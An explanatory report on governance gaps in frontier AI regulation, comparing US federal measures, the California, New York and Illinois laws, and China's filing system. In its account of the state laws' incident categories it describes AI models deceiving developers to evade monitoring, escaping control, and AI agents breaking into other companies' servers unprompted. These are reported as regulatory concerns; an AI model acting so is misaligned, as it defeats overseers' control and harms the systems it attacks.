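# Governance gaps in the countries where AI companies are based, and how regulators can constrain frontier AI development

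## What is a governance gap, and why does it matter where an AI company is based?

A small number of companies, called *frontier developers*, train models at or near the limit of what artificial intelligence (AI) can currently do. Most of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. Their models can write software and work through long technical problems with little supervision. The same skills could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so governments have begun to write rules for these developers. Those rules leave *governance gaps*, which are risks from frontier AI that no authority acts on, or that no authority has both the power and the ability to act on.

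Where a company is based matters because states enforce their laws mostly within their own territory. A government worried about a model may have no way to enforce its laws against the people training it abroad.

### Where the developers are

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capability score. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. France has Mistral AI, whose Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, compared with about 143 for a Google model from the same month. Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London and an American parent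 company, and Epoch lists it under both countries.

Other counts give the same order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and France and the United Kingdom with one each. Stanford assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so these figures do not track company headquarters exactly. The United States and China also control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls.

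### Home countries and host countries

A developer's *home country* is the country where it has its headquarters and main operations, and whose authorities can act on it directly. A *host country* is one where the developer offers its models without being based there. For OpenAI, the United States is the home country and Brazil is a host country.

If the law authorizes it, officials of the home country can inspect the company's offices and servers, question its engineers under threat of penalty, and order it to halt a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Officials of a host country can't do any of this in the home country without its government's consent, though they can write to the company and ask it to cooperate.

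In June 2026, the US government showed that a home country can affect access to a company's AI models worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that places a licence requirement on one named company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that same day. Companies that used the models through cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, wherever they were. A host country could at most have blocked the two models within its own borders. The order did not restrict training, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write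 in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted it within weeks after informal negotiations. They count it among the cases where the United States regulates AI with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

A host country controls its market, so it can make testing or an audit a condition of sale, fine the developer's local subsidiary, or bar a product. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states to use this leverage together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, under which developers would get access to the combined market only after pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

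The threat works if the developer values the market more than it dislikes the condition. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the host, because a country with no frontier developer of its own would be cutting off a technology it cannot replace at home. And a condition of sale takes effect only when a model is sold, so it may never apply to a model that a developer trains and uses only inside the company, a practice specialists call *internal deployment*.

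The distinction between home and host countries is less clear for hardware. American companies run many data centres abroad, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that the US government may be able to exercise authority over those sites through the companies that operate them. It adds that the United States would probably have to negotiate that authority with the countries where the data centres are located.

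### Five kinds of gap

Governance gaps differ in what is missing.

- No rule exists. The United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), although many states have passed laws of their own.
- The rule does not cover the conduct. California's SB 53 obliges developers to report critical safety incidents, but by the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is not in itself such an incident if nobody dies or suffers injury.
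- The regulator lacks the power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer; an analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators removed that power and gave a state department the job of making yearly recommendations.
- The regulator lacks staff or knowledge. Suppose a developer hands over its safety tests and nobody at the agency can tell whether the tests were any good.
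- The regulator does not act. Suppose the agency has the report, the experts and the power to fine, and lets the matter drop.

Each gap needs a different repair. A legislature can fill a missing rule by passing a law, but a law alone does not give an agency experienced machine-learning engineers. The gaps are also hard to tell apart from outside. When an agency stays silent after an accident, the public cannot tell whether it lacks the power to act, does not understand what happened, has decided to do nothing, or is still working on it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but the inquiry is too recent to show which of these explanations applies. Sometimes it is also unclear which agency should act. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI,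 but What About the Government?* complains that nobody has said which US agency judges whether AI companies keep their commitments to the government.

A host country can write a broad rule but still lack the power to enforce it when the evidence is in an office abroad. A home country can reach that evidence, and its gaps are more likely to be missing rules or a reluctance to use the powers it has. Many host countries also lack binding rules for some risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found one jurisdiction with no governance of general-purpose AI at all.

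### Standards, visibility and compliance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out an early plan for closing such gaps. It proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for setting safety standards, with AI researchers, outside safety experts and consumer representatives taking part. The resulting standards could later become law. The second was giving regulators visibility into how companies develop frontier models. The third was a set of mechanisms to make companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with the power to fine, or a licence that companies would need before releasing a model. The paper argued that voluntary schemes alone would probably not be enough, but also warned that a badly designed regime could stifle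 innovation.

American states have since built mainly on the visibility part. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in December 2026 several federal bills were still circulating in Congress, with no agreement on what a final law should contain, and that the accord the heads of the large AI companies had signed with President Trump was voluntary.

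Visibility matters because of an *information gap*. The developer knows how it trained a model, what its tests found and what nearly went wrong, while the regulator knows only what the company publishes or must hand over by law. Companies are publishing less. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training duration of several of their largest systems. Regulators can narrow the gap with mandatory reports, audits and legal protection for employees who speak up. Anderljung and colleagues recommend all of these, but caution that a government file on a frontier model is itself worth stealing, so agencies should collect only what they need and limit who sees it.

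Part of the gap would remain even if developers were completely honest, because they do not fully understand their own models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and tests can miss them. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they do what they do.

How much this ignorance matters depends on when a rule applies. Some rules apply before any harm occurs, such as requirements to assess a model's risks, publish safety plans or obtain a licence. Others apply afterwards, such as liability for damage, criminal law and the duty to report an accident. The penalty for breaking the first kind of rule usually comes later too, but licensing is an exception because the activity may not start without a licence. Governments already require prior permission in aviation,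 power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

The argument for acting beforehand is strongest when the harm is irreversible. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, and a fine would not have undone the leak. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it, when a host country's conditions of sale do not yet apply and only the home country can require better security.

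Regulators have a harder job under prior rules, however, because they must decide what is dangerous before anything has happened. AEI prefers to start with mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Even Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities. The Cato Institute worries that a government able to hold back a model for safety reasons could also hold one back because it dislikes the model's politics.

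### How laws pick out frontier models

Any rule for frontier developers has to say who they are. Most laws so far have used *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

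where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would put it just over the EU threshold. The EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer.

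Compute is a practical measure because it tends to rise with capability and a company can calculate it before training begins, when there is not yet a model to test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds simple and clean, "albeit imprecise", and treats them as a way to select models for closer examination.

The imprecision is large and grows with time. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and scores it at 126 on its capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a fifth of that and scores 145, so it falls below the European threshold even though it is much more capable than GPT-4, which is above it. Better algorithms explain part of the change. Another part comes from *inference*, the computation a model performs when someone uses it.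 A model that reasons at length, or tries a problem many times, can do better with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system designed to use inference in these ways. None of the threshold regimes examined in the paper imposes duties based on inference.

The information gap also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which models cross a compute threshold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which would put the model above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Epoch marks the estimate as speculative because OpenAI has not published the figure, and outsiders have to infer such figures from hardware and test scores.

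One alternative is a moving threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that covers any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest used so far. If xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch guesses, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 or higher. GPT-5 would be covered, but Kimi K2 Thinking would fall well below the threshold. A moving threshold therefore keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it doesn't make compute a better measure of danger. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, and it must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary.

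Some laws add a test of company size. California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only a "large" one, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must write and publish a full safety framework. The threshold is meant to spare small firms the paperwork. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised it from $100 million in response to opposition to the bill. But revenue is a weak indicator of what a model can do, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had cited DeepSeek as evidence that a small entity can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

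## What does US law require of frontier developers?

Federal law requires almost nothing of frontier developers beyond what it requires of every other company. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. Developers must follow general federal laws, such as those on export control, fraud and computer intrusion, and can join two voluntary White House schemes. Only states have imposed binding duties specifically on frontier developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

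### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending government computers. Its section on frontier models gave a group of agencies sixty days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to their models.

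The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses the classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and therefore falls under the framework. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

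Under the order, the 30-day period falls before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, which can be long before the public gets it. Many summaries suggest a later period. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, for example, describes it as 30 days before deployment. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to selected partners such as large technology companies and banks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it added another 150 organisations to the group that day. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still meet the order's terms.

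Under the order, designation depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not be designated. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check where the NSA has set the threshold.

The order does not require a developer to act on a bad result. Officials could advise a company to delay a release, and the company could go ahead anyway. Section 3(c) also says that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to that section and does not affect the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used export control law to send Anthropic its licence letter ten days later, which a developer would have had no warning of from reading the June order.

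Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version, Fortune reported.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The White House announced that it had met the deadline, and on 3 and 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. CBS News reported on 10 September that the government had not published it, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Without the text, the public cannot tell for how long a developer that claims to be cooperating has handed over a model. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer was still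 arguing that voluntary testing was no substitute for compulsory review, according to MeriTalk. He has introduced a bill that would make NSA review mandatory.

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The statutes it lists, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, already apply to everyone, including developers. But Congress wrote them with human offenders in mind, and the 2026 break-ins raised the question of how they apply when an agent does something nobody told it to do.

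### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a partisan outlet, reproduces much of its wording. Each company promises four things:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
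2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same check from outside.
4. It will set up an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the reports of all these people and see that the company acts on them.

Companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but the law requires that audit, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does it badly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". No agency is responsible for checking whether the companies keep the four promises, and there is no fine for breaking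 them.

Even a regulator with the power to enforce the accord would have trouble showing a breach. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves. The auditor must judge whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and none of the four promises includes publishing them or sending them to the government.

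The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On the same day, Trump signed another order directing agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. A definition imposes no duties, but lawmakers could use it in a later law to specify which companies are covered.

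### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, covers a company once it starts a training run above 10^26 operations, even if it does not release the model. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

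Most of the law depends on the term *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

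A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document on how it deals with catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, its response when a model crosses one, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal deployment, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

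The law makes whatever the company has promised legally binding, but it doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the response. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and then releases a model without the test, the state can sue. Had it promised only to consider such a test, the state could not sue it for skipping the test, so a cautious lawyer will prefer that wording. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

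**Transparency reports.** A developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller frontier developer, this is little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

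The law requires no transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because it counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it. Instead, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

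**Critical safety incidents.** Every frontier developer, large or small, must report these. There are four types:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

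Only the last type can apply when nobody has come to harm. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and cost it a few million dollars, but never deceived its own developer, the incident would fit none of the four types. A real incident raised this problem in July 2026.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents every year.

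The law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

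An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and needs to show only that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The new provisions offer less protection to engineers outside the safety teams, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

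The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for a bigger one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. SB 53 gives people injured by a model no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights unchanged. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

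The same penalty applies when a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could give the White House accord some legal weight in California. A signatory would not break any law by ignoring the accord, but it might violate SB 53 if it announced that its controls had passed an audit they had failed.

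Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) assesses the law against ten principles for AI governance, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. It also expresses doubt that disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

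*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the design of SB 53. It argues that regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The report concedes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports, both of which have a stake in the matter.

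SB 53 is a real advance on voluntary disclosure as a way of collecting information, because a large developer can no longer drop its safety framework or stay silent about its risk assessments without breaking the law. However, it is a weak restraint on dangerous models. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules, but the act gives the state no power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

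### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature first passed was tougher than the final version. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul Enacts New York's AI Safety and Transparency Bill*, and required annual safety reviews. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced most of the text with text from California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

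Both states now use the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, four types of critical safety incident and ten safety framework topics. Some of the remaining differences matter, and they appear in the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's reporting period can also start sooner. It begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states.

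New York has also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers share its costs. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no comparable general power to make rules.

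A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact, and must be renewed every two years. Operating without one is illegal, which makes the requirement somewhat like a licence. However, the statement contains nothing about safety, and the act gives the office no express power to turn a company away because its model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any share of the costs it owes.

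New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law. Like California's law, it gives injured people no right to sue for a violation.

The act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state. It therefore applies to a company based in San Francisco or Beijing if the company's model runs in New York and it meets the other conditions. But the state would have the same trouble as any host country in collecting a fine from a Chinese developer with no American offices. Many Chinese models may not be covered at all. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, is far below the compute threshold.

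### Illinois and the first mandatory audit

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Much of it resembles the California and New York laws. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment, and, as in New York, file disclosure statements and pay fees. Employees get whistleblower protection, as in California. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

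Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit as a check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and notes that some industry groups still object to it.

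An audit of this sort would help fill a gap in SB 53. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the Attorney General first has to find out, and most of the evidence is inside the company. An auditor with access to the records could find the breach. The auditor would not judge whether the framework itself was any good, so a developer with a vague one could pass every year.

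Nobody will know for some time how the Illinois law works in practice. Its rules on disclosure statements and whistleblowers apply from 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028.

Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, and identifies the Attorney General as the only enforcer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm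 wrote before the governor signed the bill, describes an enforcement role for the emergency-management agency as well.

Lawyers disagree on whether the three laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they form a de facto national standard because the developers sell everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar view. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to the 72-hour deadline and calls New York's law yet another unique state standard.

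A developer can meet most of its obligations in each of the three states by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours and commissioning one audit. But it can't rely on this arrangement lasting, because New York's office can add requirements and the federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws.

### What SB 1047 would have added

California nearly had a much stricter law two years earlier. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the veto down to fears for the state's competitiveness in AI and lists four requirements that SB 53 dropped or softened. Developers would have had to

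- build in a way to shut a model down,
- test models extensively before launch and keep testing them afterwards,
- accept liability for harm, which the firm describes as strict liability, meaning that a company can owe damages even if it took proper care,
- report incidents within 72 hours.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 came out of that process, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63* called it the "weaker sequel".

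The two bills differ in approach as well as strictness. SB 1047 would have required developers to take specific measures with their models, whatever their own policies said. SB 53 lets each developer decide what to do, and the state then holds it to that decision. For example, a developer that couldn't shut down a model across all its servers would have violated SB 1047, but it violates SB 53 only if its framework promised that capability.

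Of the four requirements, only the 72-hour deadline has since become law, in New York and Illinois. No state requires a shutdown mechanism or a fixed set of tests for frontier models, and none of the three laws gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue the developer.

### The three state laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state | Frontier developers active at least partly in the state; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
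| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; transparency reports; internal-deployment summaries; incident reports; whistleblower protection | As California, without whistleblower protection; disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As California; disclosure statement and fees; annual independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
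| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Attorney General; the Department of Financial Services office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; accounts differ on whether the emergency-management agency also enforces |
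| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

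## What do China and the United Kingdom require of the developers based there?

China requires a chatbot to pass a government review before a company can offer it to the public, which no US state does. The review mostly concerns the content of the chatbot's answers, and it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind, has no law written for frontier developers. It relies on companies to let government researchers test their models, and a company can stop cooperating without breaking any law.

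### China's filing system

China's main rules for products such as chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which helps foreign companies publish apps there. They also cover companies that have no app of their own but sell other firms access to their models.

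If a company's AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Filing applies to companies that developed or fine-tuned a model, or that run one independently. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration.

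The company assesses the service itself and submits the report when it files, under the technical document reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A newer national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, describes the main tests:

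- Reviewers check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. An automated scan of a tenth of the data must find more than 98 per cent acceptable.
- The model answers 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model gets 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

A model must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

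The standard is formally a recommendation, as the GB/T in its number indicates. But the Cyberspace Administration decides which filings to approve, and once it judges them by the standard, companies have little choice but to comply.

It is harder to establish what happens to a company that fails. Tech Jack Solutions finds no publicly disclosed denials. The regulator returns a weak filing with comments, and the company revises it and tries again. This is gentler than a formal refusal, but it may leave the company waiting without a decision it could challenge.

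### What the Chinese tests leave out

The standard is aimed mainly at services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). This criterion concerns a service's influence on the public, so a model that was excellent at hacking but had no public users would not meet it.

The review's contents have the same emphasis. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the 2024 technical document lists 31 risks in five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in services that need to be accurate. An October 2023 draft also told companies to blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or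 inappropriate. The translator's introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written by the standards committee TC260, points out guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

Pass marks of 90 or 95 per cent make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome answers, where one more bad answer does limited harm. They work badly for catastrophic misuse, because a model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, even if one of those answers were a workable recipe for a pathogen.

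Chinese officials know about these dangers. The 2024 document told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, but that instruction is too vague to test compliance against. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, goes further and discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. In the same month, the standards committee issued a guide to grading and responding to security incidents in generative AI services, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). This guide is also only advice on good practice.

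China's amended Cybersecurity Law is binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or report a loss of control, but regulators could later create such duties and cite it as their basis.

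None of these rules requires a frontier developer to assess catastrophic misuse or loss of control against a fixed limit. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so the filing system does not cover internal deployment. It also appears not to cover models whose weights a Chinese company publishes for users abroad. California's SB 53 requires less before release, but it makes large developers report to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use.

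The authorities justify the system by citing the rapid spread of generative AI and the many new cybersecurity risks it has brought. The introduction to the national standard says these risks make safety baselines "urgently necessary". The Interim Measures call for equal weight on development and security. Filing fits that aim fairly well, because the government controls what reaches a mass audience while laboratories can go on experimenting.

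### Enforcement in China

An undated count by Tech Jack Solutions gives 796 services that have completed filing nationally and 481 registered locally. The regulator publishes lists of these services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records one release on 11 November 2025, for services filed in September and October. The lists include only services that completed the process, so they don't show how many companies gave up or whether the regulator ever held a model back because it was dangerous.

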